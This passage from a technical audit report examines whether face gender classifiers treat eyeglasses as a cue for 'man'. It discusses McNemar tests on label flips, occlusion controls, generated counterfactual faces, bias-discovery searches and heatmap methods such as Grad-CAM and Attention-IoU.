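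The most serious error is in the preprint's caption to the glasses results, where Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues explain the column "mal to fem" as flips from female to male, and "fem to mal" as the reverse. The column headings are right, since the text of both versions describes the flips as going from female to male. A reader who trusted the caption would wrongly conclude that glasses make the networks label men "woman". The journal version drops the faulty explanation.

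Both versions also give the number of test glasses as eight in one place and nine in another. Nine is more likely, because two of the average flip counts in the table end in .7, which is possible when averaging nine whole numbers but not eight.

The last mistake is an F1 score of 98.78 for one of the retrained DenseNet models. The same row gives a score of 95.59 after glasses are added and a difference of 1.18, so the starting score should be about 96.77. The printed figure is probably a typo for 96.78. The error doesn't affect the results for the untreated networks, but it makes retraining appear to have improved DenseNet's ordinary accuracy by almost two points.

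### Testing whether the direction could be chance

Each photograph appears twice in this experiment, once with the added glasses and once without, so a test that assumes two separate samples would be wrong. McNemar's test is the standard choice for paired yes/no results. It ignores the photographs whose label stayed the same and asks whether the changes were equally likely in both directions. With $b$ flips from "woman" to "man" and $c$ from "man" to "woman", the statistic is

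$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. *Biostatistics*, a tutorial on two-by-two tables, applies it to 156 patients before and after back surgery. After the operation, 37 patients could newly walk more than 500 metres and 20 no longer could, which gives 5.07.

For DenseNet,

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(817.7-90.7)^2}{908.4} \approx 582$$

and the corresponding values are about 265 for EfficientNet and 156 for ViT. (The counts are fractional because they are averages over several pairs of glasses. An auditor with the raw data should run the test separately for each pair.) Chance is not a serious explanation for imbalances this large.

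The test does assume that the photographs are independent of each other, which is doubtful for a collection of celebrities. If one actress appears twenty times and her label flips every time, that is closer to one observation than to twenty. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, which had the same problem with several answers from each family, used an adjusted version by Durkalski and colleagues:

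$$\chi^2_v = \frac{\left(\sum_k (b_k-c_k)/n_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \left((b_k-c_k)/n_k\right)^2}$$

Here $b_k$ and $c_k$ are the flips in each direction among the $n_k$ photographs of person $k$. The published totals don't allow this calculation, but they do allow a pessimistic estimate. The IMDB collection has about 23 photographs per celebrity. If everyone in the test set had 23, and all of a person's photographs flipped together, the adjusted values would be the ordinary ones divided by 23, or about 25, 12 and 7, which would all still be significant.

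In a small audit, the auditor has to choose the version of McNemar's test more carefully. Suppose there are only 11 flips, nine from "woman" to "man" and two the other way. The exact version gives a p-value of 0.065, and the ordinary formula gives 0.035. The mid-p version, a compromise that counts only half the probability of the observed result, gives 0.039. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared the versions in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* and concluded that the mid-p and ordinary ones are better than the exact one. *TRIAGE*, a review of ways to evaluate medical AI, notes that analysts often prefer mid-p for small and moderate samples.

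McNemar's test measures only the imbalance between flips from "woman" to "man" and flips from "man" to "woman". If glasses caused 450 of each, the statistic would be zero, even though the classifier was reacting to the glasses. The auditor should therefore report the flip rate alongside the statistic. A significant result also does not identify the cause, since anything that flips more women than men can produce one.

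### What the direction shows about the cause

Adding glasses to every face made DenseNet flip nine labels to "man" for every one it flipped to "woman". This suggests that the model had learned to associate glasses with men, since that cue can flip labels only towards "man", while hiding the eyes should cause errors in both directions. Some occlusion or misread frames may explain the flips to "woman".

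Eye makeup weakens the argument. Kuehlkamp and colleagues found visible cosmetics in just over 60% of their close-up images of women's eyes and in none of those of men's eyes. If a classifier relied on such makeup and glasses covered it, most of the flips would go from "woman" to "man" even if the classifier had never learned anything about glasses.

Some evidence suggests that covering the eyes doesn't always affect women more. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) added sunglasses to photographs and measured how far the match scores between pictures of the same person shifted. They shifted by 2.67 standard deviations for women and 2.83 for men. But recognising a person is a different task from labelling their gender, where makeup may matter much more.

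Scores are more informative than flips here. Suppose glasses add the same weight $w$ to everyone's score for "man", and also hide evidence worth $h$ that had supported the correct label. The average change is then $d_W = w + h$ for women and $d_M = w - h$ for men, so

$$w = \frac{d_W + d_M}{2}, \qquad h = \frac{d_W - d_M}{2}$$

Suppose adding glasses raises the "male" score by 3 for women and by 1 for men. The average of the two, 2, is the weight the classifier gives to glasses, and half the difference, 1, is the weight of the evidence the glasses hide. This calculation assumes that men and women lose the same amount of evidence. If women lost 2 because the glasses hid makeup and men lost nothing, the formula would give glasses a weight of 1 when the true weight was zero.

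A clear rise in men's scores would be harder to attribute to the glasses covering their eyes. Covering a man's eyes shouldn't make a classifier more confident that he is a man, unless his eyes had been counting against that label. Flips can't reveal such a rise, because a man already labelled "man" keeps that label when the classifier becomes more confident. The 2020 skin-lesion study reported changes in score, but the glasses study reported only flips and F1.

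If a network gave the Gdańsk imbalance its statistically correct weight, adding glasses would make it reclassify as men only those women it had previously rated less than about 89% likely to be women. If it also reclassifies many women rated above that level, it is either relying on glasses more than the training data justify or reacting to something else, such as the covered eyes.

An auditor can also compare women who wear eye makeup with women who don't. If glasses change the predicted gender by covering the eyes, they should do so more often for women with makeup. A classifier that has learned glasses as a gender cue should instead change its prediction more often for women without makeup, whose scores probably start closer to the decision boundary.

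### Controls for the occlusion effect

In the 2020 study, Mikołajczyk and colleagues added black frames and ruler marks to skin-lesion images. As a control, they also added red circles, which did not occur in the skin-lesion collections. The frames moved the scores by more than 30 percentage points on average, while the ruler marks and the circles each moved them by about 2, so by that measure the ruler marks had no more effect than an arbitrary object. The glasses experiment had no such control, so it doesn't show how many labels would have flipped if the team had pasted something meaningless across the eyes.

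Three simple variations on the pasted glasses would supply one:

| Added to the face | If glasses are a learned cue | If the effect is occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| A plain bar covering the same area | Few flips | About as many flips as glasses |
| Frames without lenses | Nearly as many flips as full glasses | Few flips |
| Dark lenses instead of clear ones | Little difference | Many more flips |

A plain black bar is not a neutral choice, because black pixels can themselves change a classifier's labels. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in photographs of everyday objects and animals. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, began to label the pictures "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton", apparently because of the pattern of black squares. Its labels changed quickly even when the researchers covered the least important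 parts of the picture first.

A black bar across the eyes could easily have a similar effect, and it also looks rather like sunglasses. It would be safer to try several fills, such as skin colour, blur and random noise, and to put the same bar on the forehead or chin to show how the network reacts to any foreign object. For a Vision Transformer, leaving out the patches around the eyes would be cleaner, because it would measure the occlusion effect without pasting anything on the face. When Jain and colleagues left out the patches they wanted to hide, the network mostly kept its original answer.

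The auditor can then compare the glasses and the bar on the same photographs, using McNemar's test again. Suppose that among 1,000 women, glasses flip 140 labels, the bar flips 60, and 45 of those labels are flipped by both. Then 95 labels flip only with glasses and 15 only with the bar, so $\chi^2 = 80^2/110 \approx 58$. This would be good evidence that glasses have an effect beyond that of the bar.

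Frames without lenses leave the eyes visible, so any remaining flips in predicted gender are unlikely to come from occlusion. The network could still be mistaking thick frames for heavy eyebrows. Testing thin, thick and rimless versions would help distinguish that mistake from a learned link between glasses and gender.

**Clear and dark lenses.** The Gdańsk team's glasses include sunglasses, and the published flip rates are averages over all the test pairs, which could hide a large difference between clear and dark lenses. If two of nine pairs were sunglasses and each flipped 25% of DenseNet's labels, the other seven would need to flip only about 3% each to produce the average of 7.8%. *Face Synthesis for Eyeglass-Robust Face Recognition* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes the effect of thin glasses on face recognition as tiny and that of sunglasses as severe.

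More flips with dark lenses than with clear ones would suggest occlusion, but the training photographs could complicate the comparison. If women in those photographs wore sunglasses about as often as men did, a network could have learned to associate clear glasses, but not sunglasses, with men. The Gdańsk count combines the two, so the auditor should count them separately.

The experiment can also be reversed by editing real glasses out of photographs, which avoids pasted frames. If a network labels a woman "man" in her own glasses and "woman" once they are removed, the glasses probably caused the error. The editing must also remove the shadows that glasses cast on the face. Lyu, Wang and Xu (2022), in *Portrait Eyeglasses and Shadow Removal by Leveraging 3D Synthetic Data*, built a tool that removes both. They trained it on computer-generated portraits because matching photographs with and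 without glasses are scarce.

Removing glasses from a photograph requires the software to invent what they concealed. Liu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Glare*, face this problem even though they remove only reflections and leave the glasses in place. They point out that nobody can check the restored eyes against the original photograph, because it doesn't show them. If the software gives a woman darker lashes than she has, the classifier may switch to "woman" because of the lashes. Removal also does little to separate a learned cue from occlusion, since it takes away the glasses and uncovers the eyes at the same time.

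Without these controls, the best available evidence against a pure occlusion effect is that the same networks' predictions flipped 1.8 to 3.8 times less often after retraining with glasses added at random to both classes. We would expect this drop if the networks had learned to use glasses as a gender cue. But retraining also exposed the networks to covered eyes, which could have reduced the occlusion effect as well.

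### Pasted glasses and real ones

The Gdańsk team placed each pair of glasses a third of the way down the face and did not rotate or resize it, to avoid odd positions. This works for an upright face that fills the picture in the usual way. On a tilted head, the glasses will sit at an angle to the eyes, and on a loosely cropped face they may land on the forehead. Flat images of glasses also lack the shadows, reflections and distortion of real lenses.

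Pasted-on glasses could bias the flip rate in either direction. They could disturb a network more than real glasses would because they look odd, which would make the rate too high, or they could disturb it less, which would make the rate too low. Studies of face recognition found the second effect with simulated face masks. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a system is set to make false matches and false rejections equally often. In *The Effect of Wearing a Face Mask on Face Image Quality* (2021), this rate was 59% lower for one system and 41% lower for another with simulated masks than with real ones. *Masked Face Recognition* (2021) found that the gap depends on the system. One network's error rate was 7.7% with simulated masks and 18.9% with real ones, while another's was almost the same with both, at 15.4% and 15.6%. The gap could vary in the same way for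 glasses, so an auditor can't apply a single correction to every classifier.

More realistic images reduce the problem. *ByeGlassesGAN* (2020) tinted the lenses and added spots of glare when it put glasses on CelebA faces. Guo and colleagues fitted a three-dimensional model of the glasses to a three-dimensional model of each face, so that the glasses followed the angle of the head. They then varied the lighting and shifted the glasses slightly from one picture to the next.

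There is good evidence that these rendered glasses resemble real ones closely enough to be useful. When Guo and colleagues added them to the training data of a recognition network, its success rate on photographs of people with and without real glasses rose from 47% to 67%, at a setting that allows one false match in a million. But they used only four shapes of glasses, and an audit would need more.

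A quick check is to run a glasses detector on the altered photographs. If the detector used to count glasses in the training data misses many of the pasted pairs, the gender classifier may not be responding to them as glasses either.

Real photographs of people wearing glasses are the best check on these findings. *AFIF4* (Afifi and Abdelhamed, 2017) presents *Specs on Faces*, a collection of 2,662 photographs of 66 men and 46 women, all wearing glasses and labelled by gender. Classifiers trained on four other collections got between 78% and 83% of these photographs right. These results don't show that the glasses caused the errors, because 1,905 of the photographs show just 12 people under deliberately harsh lighting, and the collection has no photographs of the same people without glasses for comparison.

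The MeGlass test collection has photographs of 1,710 people both with and without glasses. Its standard test set includes two photographs of each person in glasses and two without. Guo and colleagues built the collection to study face recognition, so an auditor would have to add gender labels.

Two photographs of each kind are useful because a classifier may label the same woman differently in two pictures even if she wears glasses in neither. The auditor can measure how often this happens first. If 4% of women get different labels in their two photographs without glasses, and 10% get different labels when one photograph shows them in glasses, only the extra 6 points could be due to the glasses. Even 6 points may overstate the effect, since people don't put on glasses at random. A woman who wears contact lenses and makeup to a premiere may wear glasses and no makeup at the airport, and the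 classifier could be reacting to the makeup.

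## Testing with generated faces and searching for unsuspected cues

Pasted glasses lie flat on the picture and work badly on a tilted head. An image generator can instead draw a pair into the face at the right angle and with shadows. It can also change features that can't be pasted on, such as age or hair length, so auditors can use it to look for cues they hadn't thought of. But a generator may change more of the face than they asked for.

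### How a generator changes one attribute

Many of these tests use a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator $G$ turns a list of numbers, the latent code $z$, into a picture. The discriminator classifies pictures as generated or real. After enough training, a small change to the code produces a small, smooth change in the face.

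Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, used a GAN to test a classifier that labels CelebA faces as smiling or not. They chose a smiling classifier over a gender classifier because they considered gender classification too open to abuse, but the method would be the same for either.

They first trained a generator $G$ on CelebA, along with an encoder, a network that works backwards from a picture to its code $z$. For each CelebA label, they then fitted a flat boundary between the codes of 800 photographs that had the attribute and 800 that lacked it. The attribute direction $d$ is perpendicular to that boundary. The image $G(z+\lambda d)$ shows the same face with more of the attribute when $\lambda$ is positive and less when it is negative.

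The last step was to run the classifier on the faces before and after the change. If $p$ is the classifier's probability for a picture, the average effect over many random faces is

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\,p(G(z+d)) - p(G(z))\,\right]$$

They computed the same average for the predicted labels. Flips in opposite directions cancel in that average, so they also counted each direction separately.

The smiling probability changed roughly in proportion to $\lambda$, and most for faces whose initial probability was between 0.3 and 0.7. Making a face younger or blonder, or giving it more stubble or makeup, changed the prediction even where the mouth looked the same. Denton and colleagues computed a direction for every CelebA label, including eyeglasses, but they discuss no result for that one.

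The method would be simple to adapt to this report's question. The auditor would fit a glasses direction, move women's faces along it, and record the probability of "man". Denton and colleagues recommend editing only visible characteristics, not gender itself, and glasses meet that condition. With real photographs, the auditor should compare the edited face with the generator's own unedited copy of the photograph, because the encoder never recovers a face exactly. Comparing it with the original photograph would mix the effect of the glasses with whatever the copying changed.

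### When the generator changes more than the glasses

When Denton and colleagues moved faces along the makeup direction, the generator sometimes added or removed a beard or changed the length of the hair. Heavy makeup, long hair and beardless faces tend to occur together in CelebA, and the generator had not fully learned to separate them, a problem researchers call entanglement.

Glasses are an obvious candidate for the same problem. In the Gdańsk training photographs, men are 89% of the people with glasses and 48% of those without. A boundary fitted to random samples of the two groups would partly separate men from women, so moving a woman's face across it could give her a heavier jaw as well as glasses. If older people in the collection wear glasses more often, it could also give her wrinkles.

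If a generator adds heavier facial features along with glasses, the classifier would look more dependent on glasses than it is. Suppose glasses alone add 0.5 to a woman's score for "man", and the heavier features add 1.5. The test would show an effect of 2, four times the true one. A generator trained on the same photographs as the classifier is especially risky, because the classifier is likely to associate the added features with men too.

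The error matters less when the test finds no effect. If a generator makes a woman's face older and more masculine as it adds glasses, and the classifier still labels her "woman" with the same confidence, the classifier probably doesn't rely much on glasses. But the auditor should first check that the glasses appear in the image.

Balancing the samples helps but does not solve the whole problem. Denton and colleagues made sure that smiling faces, and faces labelled "Male", were equally common on both sides of each boundary they fitted. For glasses, an auditor would balance gender and age. A sample of 800 wearers split evenly by gender would need 400 women with glasses, and the Gdańsk training set has only 334. Even after balancing, the makeup direction still altered beards and hair, because the generator had learned from the unbalanced collection.

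The 2018 study *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* avoided generators for this reason. To test whether skin tone affected a commercial gender classifier from IBM, it changed only the brightness of the skin pixels. Lightening the skin corrected the labels of 5 of the 212 dark-skinned women with one method and 9 with another. This approach doesn't extend to glasses, because no rule that simple can draw a realistic pair.

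### Checks on the edited faces

Newer editing tools often use diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in many small steps, usually guided by a written description. They have not removed the need for checking. Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2026), in *Counterface*, generated faces with a diffusion model and edited them with either a diffusion tool or a GAN, depending on which handled the attribute better. They produced 144,000 candidate pairs covering 20 attributes and eight demographic groups, and kept a pair only if it passed three checks. Their aim was to test face recognition, but the checks apply equally well to gender classification:

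| Check | What it requires | What it means for glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A natural-looking face of the same person | The frames sit on the nose and ears, and the face hasn't become someone else's |
| Correctness | The requested change took place | One picture has glasses and the other has none |
| Specificity | Nothing else changed | Hair, skin, makeup, facial hair and apparent age are the same in both |

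The third check was the hardest to pass. Only 11,821 (44%) of the 26,733 pairs that passed the first two also passed the third. When Ramesh and colleagues repeated their recognition tests without the third check, measured error rates rose for most combinations of attribute and group, especially for facial hair and items that cover part of the face. Unwanted changes to the images had made the recognition systems look more sensitive to these attributes than they were.

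Glasses were among the easier edits, with an average pass rate of 86%, compared with 38% for heavy makeup. But the averages hide a difference between men and women:

| Group | Glasses, men | Glasses, women | Sunglasses, men | Sunglasses, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian | 87% | 90% | 62% | 85% |
| Black | 100% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Indian | 95% | 51% | 75% | 91% |
| White | 100% | 99% | 66% | 68% |
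| Average | 95% | 77% | 66% | 77% |

Nearly a quarter of the edits that added glasses to women failed, compared with about one in twenty for men. We would expect this if the tools had learned glasses mainly from pictures of men. But this explanation is only a guess, because the sunglasses figures show the opposite pattern and the published rates don't show which check an edit failed. An auditor who skips the checks will probably have more faulty pictures of women in glasses, the group the audit is about, than of men in glasses.

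Passing automated checks doesn't guarantee that a pair of generated images meets the requirements. Ramesh and colleagues checked the attributes with vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, then asked people to review a sample of the accepted pairs. At least one person agreed that the pair met the requirements in 84% of cases, but a majority agreed in only 63%.

The specificity check also omits some features that matter for gender. It compares the 20 attributes in the collection, which include beards, lipstick and hair length but not age, eyebrows or jaw shape. A pair of images could therefore pass even if the woman looks ten years older with glasses. An auditor would have to add the missing features to the list.

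Using a gender classifier to check whether the edit made the face more masculine would be circular. Ramesh and colleagues similarly avoided using a recognition model to check identity, because it would have favoured faces that such models already recognise. People are a better choice. Denton and colleagues proposed asking viewers whether they notice a change in some other attribute, but left the experiment for later. For glasses, the auditor could cover the eye region in both pictures and ask which face looks older and which looks more masculine. If only the glasses changed, the answers should split about evenly. With 400 independent pairs, a split outside roughly 45% to 55% would be a warning that the edit changed something else.

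As a second check, which needs no viewers, the auditor can cut the frames and lenses out of the edited picture, paste them onto the unedited copy, and run the classifier on the result. If the full edit moves the score by 2 and the pasted glasses move it by 0.5, most of the effect came from changes elsewhere in the face. The pasted region still includes any changes to the eyes behind the lenses, so the auditor can't tell from this check whether the classifier learned glasses as a cue or is responding to the eyes being obscured.

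### Searching without a suspect

All the tests so far begin with someone suspecting that glasses affect the classifier. Several groups have instead built methods that search for whatever changes a classifier's output, and people then name what the search finds. If glasses were one of the strongest cues for gender, we might expect these searches to find them.

*Explaining in Style* (2021) presents StylEx, a system that trains a generator together with the classifier under examination. The training penalises the generator if the classifier gives a different answer for the generator's copy of a photograph than for the original, so the generator has to reproduce the details the classifier uses. The system then varies the generator's internal settings one at a time. It picks the setting that changes the classifier's score most on average, sets aside the photographs on which that change had a large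 effect, and repeats the search on the rest.

The researchers applied the method to classifiers of perceived age and perceived gender trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 high-quality face photographs. They show the top four attributes for each classifier in pictures. Everyone they asked to describe the top attribute for age used the word "glasses". This is the clearest finding about glasses from any of these searches, but it concerns the age classifier, not the gender classifier.

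*Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (Li, Hoogs and Xu, 2022) reports that the attributes for gender included lipstick, eyebrow thickness and nose width. Glasses are not among these three, but the list is partial. The eyebrow finding lends some support to the conjecture that a gender classifier could mistake dark frames for heavy brows.

StylEx ranks an attribute by how much the classifier's score changes when the generator applies it, so it doesn't matter that few people in the collection wear glasses. An attribute missing from its list may still affect the score, but less than the listed ones do. No single attribute explained the gender classifier's decisions, but changing up to ten of them flipped its label on 83% of 1,000 photographs.

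In *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, Li and Xu (2021) searched a generator's latent space for the direction that changes a classifier's output most. For a gender classifier, the obvious direction is gender itself, so they penalized directions that resemble it. The search also ruled out glasses in advance. They tested two gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and one on FFHQ, each with two generators.

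To learn what the search ought to find, so that they could judge whether it worked, they measured which of four known directions (age, smiling, eyeglasses and pose) changed the gender prediction most. In the examples they show, pose changed it more than eyeglasses or either of the other two.

Their figures also put a rough upper limit on the effect of glasses. Each test used a series of six pictures, and the strongest of the four attributes changed the probability of "man" by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points between consecutive pictures, depending on the classifier and generator. Over five steps, that adds up to 30 to 50 points. Glasses can't have had a larger effect than the strongest attribute, but their effect could still have been substantial.

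Li and Xu then set the search to avoid all four known attributes, and it found lighting and baldness or hair length. This is not evidence against glasses as a cue, because they were among the attributes excluded. Li and Xu acknowledge that moving along the lighting direction also changed beards, so some of these findings may have the same entanglement problem.

In *Plausible Counterfactuals*, Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser (2020) used an existing face editor that can change 13 CelebA attributes, including eyeglasses. For each photograph, they searched for combinations of edits that would make a gender classifier give the wrong answer while keeping the face realistic and the changes small. These aims conflict, so the search produces a range of compromises instead of one best picture.

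The search repeatedly changed hair colour, making men blond to get the answer "female" and darkening women's hair to get the answer "male". The researchers suspected that the many blonde women in CelebA were responsible, so they retrained the classifier without their photographs. In the new examples, a man's face could lose the label "male" without turning blond, and a woman's face changed label through edits such as a different fringe and an older appearance. Hair colour still seemed to have some influence on how women's faces were classified, but less than before.

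Removing the suspected photographs and looking again is a good design, and an auditor could do the same with men in glasses. The evidence is weaker than the design. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser show a few faces and give no totals, so readers can't tell how often the search selected hair or glasses. Five of the 13 attributes concern the hair on the head, so the search had more ways to select hair than glasses, and there was no makeup attribute. Gender was also one of the 13, so part of a successful edit could have been a change of gender.

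Li and colleagues searched real photographs instead of generating faces. They trained a second network to split photographs with the same gender label into two groups, so that the classifier's average confidence in the correct label differed as much as possible between them. For a CelebA gender classifier, the groups differed in how much hair was visible. The women in the examples all had long hair, but in some pictures the pose, the hairstyle or an object hid much of it, and the classifier was less confident that those pictures showed women. The comparison includes different pictures of the same woman, so her face shape is an unlikely explanation, though pose could be part of it.

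This method avoids entanglement in a generator, but it is almost blind to rare items. Without some constraint, the second network could put every photograph in one group, so Li and colleagues added a penalty for unequal groups. For a clear-cut division, the two parts of their formula together amount to maximising

$$\text{gap in average confidence} \times 2s$$

where $s$ is the smaller group's share of the photographs. In the Gdańsk training set, 1.44% of women wear glasses, which makes $2s$ about 0.029. An even division by hair that changed the average confidence by 3 percentage points would therefore beat a division by glasses that changed it by 100. The search would almost certainly miss glasses in a collection like that, however badly the classifier treated the women who wore them.

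### Glasses compared with hair and makeup

There is more evidence that gender classifiers use hair and makeup as cues than that they use glasses. Li and colleagues also tested an ordinary CelebA gender classifier on four groups: men and women, each with and without lipstick. Its accuracy averaged 87% across the groups but was only 54% in the worst one. Each group contains different people, so lipstick may not be the whole cause. But the result agrees with StylEx's finding for lipstick and with the 2018 study, which concluded that lip and eye makeup were strong predictors of the answer "female".

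In the 2018 study, IBM's classifier correctly classified 92% of dark-skinned women with long hair and 75% of those with short hair, compared with 99.5% and 90% for light-skinned women. Of the 33 dark-skinned women it misclassified, 29 had short hair. But when the researchers trained new classifiers on faces cropped to leave out the hair, accuracy was still much lower for dark-skinned women than for light-skinned women (66% against 80% in one version). They concluded that hair was not the reason for that gap.

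That conclusion is consistent with the searches that identified hair as a cue. The experiment shows that a gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned women can arise even when a classifier never sees hair, while the searches examine whether changing or hiding hair affects a classifier that can see it. A classifier trained without hair has to learn from something else, so its errors can't show how much the original classifier relied on hair.

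Together, the searches suggest that glasses usually affect gender classification less than hair or makeup does. The best support comes from StylEx, whose known gender attributes include lipstick but not glasses, and from the recurring hair colour in Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser's examples. Li and Xu's comparison shows only that pose had more effect than glasses, since it didn't include hair or makeup. None of these studies measured all three cues on the same faces, so they don't provide a ratio between the cues' effects.

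Glasses can still change a model's prediction when they rank below other cues, as the Gdańsk team's flip rates show. An audit should include enough women with short hair and no makeup, whose other cues are weakest, and test them with and without glasses. An average over all women could hide a high flip rate in this group.

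## Reading heatmaps and covering parts of the face

An auditor can also leave the photograph unchanged and make a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the classifier's answer. Researchers often use heatmaps to illustrate bias, but glasses are awkward to study this way because they sit over the eyes.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

One of the most popular methods comes from *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) and works on convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each one records how strongly a learned pattern, such as a dark horizontal line, is present at each position in the picture. Grad-CAM combines these maps in four steps:

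1. Choose the answer to explain, such as "man", and take the network's score $y$ for it.
2. For every cell of every feature map $A^k$, compute how much $y$ would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. This is the gradient.
3. Average the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each map, which gives each map a single weight $\alpha_k$.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together, and replace negative totals with zero.

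$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{heatmap} = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

Software then enlarges the grid and lays it over the photograph in colour.

The grid is coarse. For the two networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mention, it has 14 by 14 cells, so on a photograph 224 pixels wide each cell covers a square 16 pixels on a side. The rim of a pair of glasses, the lens and the eyelashes behind it can all fall in one cell.

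The last step also discards information that matters for glasses. Suppose a woman's eyelashes add 3 to the score for "woman" and her frames subtract 2, and both fall in the same cell. The heatmap for "woman" shows 1 in that cell, while the heatmap for "man" shows nothing because its total is −1. An auditor would conclude that the classifier uses the woman's eyes to label her correctly, and would miss that her glasses cancelled two thirds of that evidence.

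Heatmaps are most useful when the wrong cue and the right evidence are in different parts of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image-search results for each. It was 82% accurate in testing, but the heatmaps centred on faces and hairstyles, which was suspicious because a face is poor evidence of someone's job. Men appeared in 78% of the doctor pictures and women in 93% of the nurse pictures. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, a retrained network was 90% accurate on a more balanced test set. In a gender classifier, eyes and brows are part of the appearance that the label describes, so heat on the eyes is not suspicious in the same way.

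### Measuring how much two heatmaps overlap

Serianni and colleagues proposed measuring bias by comparing heatmaps. They reasoned that if a network uses gendered features to predict some other attribute, its heatmap for that attribute should resemble its heatmap for "Male". They called this measure Attention-IoU, after "intersection over union", a standard measure of how much two shapes overlap.

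The first step is to divide each heatmap by its total, so that its values add up to 1. Writing $\hat M_1$ and $\hat M_2$ for the results, the score is

$$B(M_1,M_2)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}(\hat M_1)_{ij}(\hat M_2)_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{(\hat M_1)_{ij}+(\hat M_2)_{ij}}{2}\right)^2}$$

Identical heatmaps score 1 and heatmaps with no overlap score 0. Here is an invented example with only four regions:

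| Region | Heatmap for glasses | Heatmap for gender | Product | Square of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Eyes | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.3025 |
| Nose | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0225 |
| Mouth | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.0625 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The score is 0.34/0.39, or about 0.87. That is high for two heatmaps that differ so much at the mouth. Even a heatmap with its heat split equally among the four regions would score 0.78 against the glasses heatmap. A score therefore means little until the auditor compares it with the scores of other attributes.

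The formula is also symmetric, so swapping the two heatmaps leaves the score unchanged. A high score could therefore mean either that the gender classifier relies on glasses or that the glasses classifier relies on gendered features.

### The glasses result on CelebA

Serianni and colleagues used CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 CelebA photographs with the outlines of features such as hair, eyes and glasses marked. They trained 20 ResNet-50 networks and averaged the results. Because each attribute had a single score, positive for "yes" and negative for "no", ordinary Grad-CAM would have explained only the "yes" answers. They took the gradient of the score's absolute value instead, so each heatmap showed the evidence for whichever answer the network gave.

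For each attribute, they compared the overlap with the "Male" heatmap to the correlation between the two predicted labels. The correlation is the Matthews coefficient, which for two yes/no labels is the same as the $\phi$ used earlier for the Gdańsk photographs. These are the five attributes that they examined in detail:

| Attribute | Correlation with "Male" (size only) | Heatmap overlap with "Male" |
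|---|---|---|
| Wearing Lipstick | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Mustache | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Wavy Hair | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Blond Hair | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.26 | 0.86 |

Across all 40 attributes, overlap was generally higher when the correlation was stronger. Eyeglasses were an exception. They had the weakest correlation in the table but a higher overlap than either kind of hair. The lowest overlap was 0.63, for black hair, so 0.86 is well towards the top of the range.

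Serianni and colleagues suspected that the two heatmaps covered the eye region for different reasons, which would be a simpler explanation than bias. The heat for "Male" fell mostly on the eyes, eyebrows and mouth, and the heat for "Eyeglasses" on the eyes, eyebrows and nose. The researchers had already listed as a weakness of their method that a heatmap records position but not shape, colour or texture.

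To check, they trained one set of gender models only on people wearing glasses and another only on people without them. They argued that if the gender and glasses classifiers had been using the same features, those features would still be useful and the heatmaps would still highlight the eyes. In the models trained on people with glasses, the heatmaps mainly highlighted the mouth. They concluded that glasses had hidden the useful features around the eyes, and that the original overlap occurred because the two classifiers used features in the same location, not because of bias.

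### Why that experiment does not rule out a shortcut

The conclusion about location is convincing, but the conclusion about bias does not follow. This objection comes from analysing the design, and Serianni and colleagues don't discuss it.

A shortcut needs variation. Let $g$ be 1 for a face with glasses and 0 for one without, and write a gender classifier's score as

$$f(x) = b + w\,g + h(x)$$

where $b$ is a constant, $w$ is the weight on glasses, and $h(x)$ is the evidence from everything else. In a training set where everyone wears glasses, $g$ is always 1, so the score is $(b+w)+h(x)$. Only the sum of $b$ and $w$ affects the predictions, and no photograph in the set can show how much of it belongs to glasses. In the set without glasses, $g$ is always 0 and $w$ disappears altogether.

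Neither set would lead a network to associate glasses with men. The heat should therefore move away from the eyes whether or not the network would have learned that shortcut from mixed photographs, so the experiment can't distinguish the two cases. A network trained on mixed photographs might still use the eyes on bare faces and treat frames as evidence for "man".

The shift to the mouth does suggest that the models did not rely heavily on differences between men's and women's frames, because frame styles still varied among the people with glasses. It also suggests that glasses hide evidence a gender classifier would otherwise use, which is necessary for the occlusion effect.

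A better design would keep both kinds of face and change only how strongly glasses correlate with gender. Serianni and colleagues did this for hair, training models on subsets with different correlations between the hair label and "Male". As the correlation weakened, the overlap fell for wavy hair but hardly changed for blond hair, so they suspected that some unlabelled feature caused the overlap for blond hair. Nobody has published the same experiment for glasses. It should measure flip rates as well as heatmaps, because a classifier could stop using glasses while its heatmap still highlighted the eyes behind them.

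### When a heatmap misses a cue or invents one

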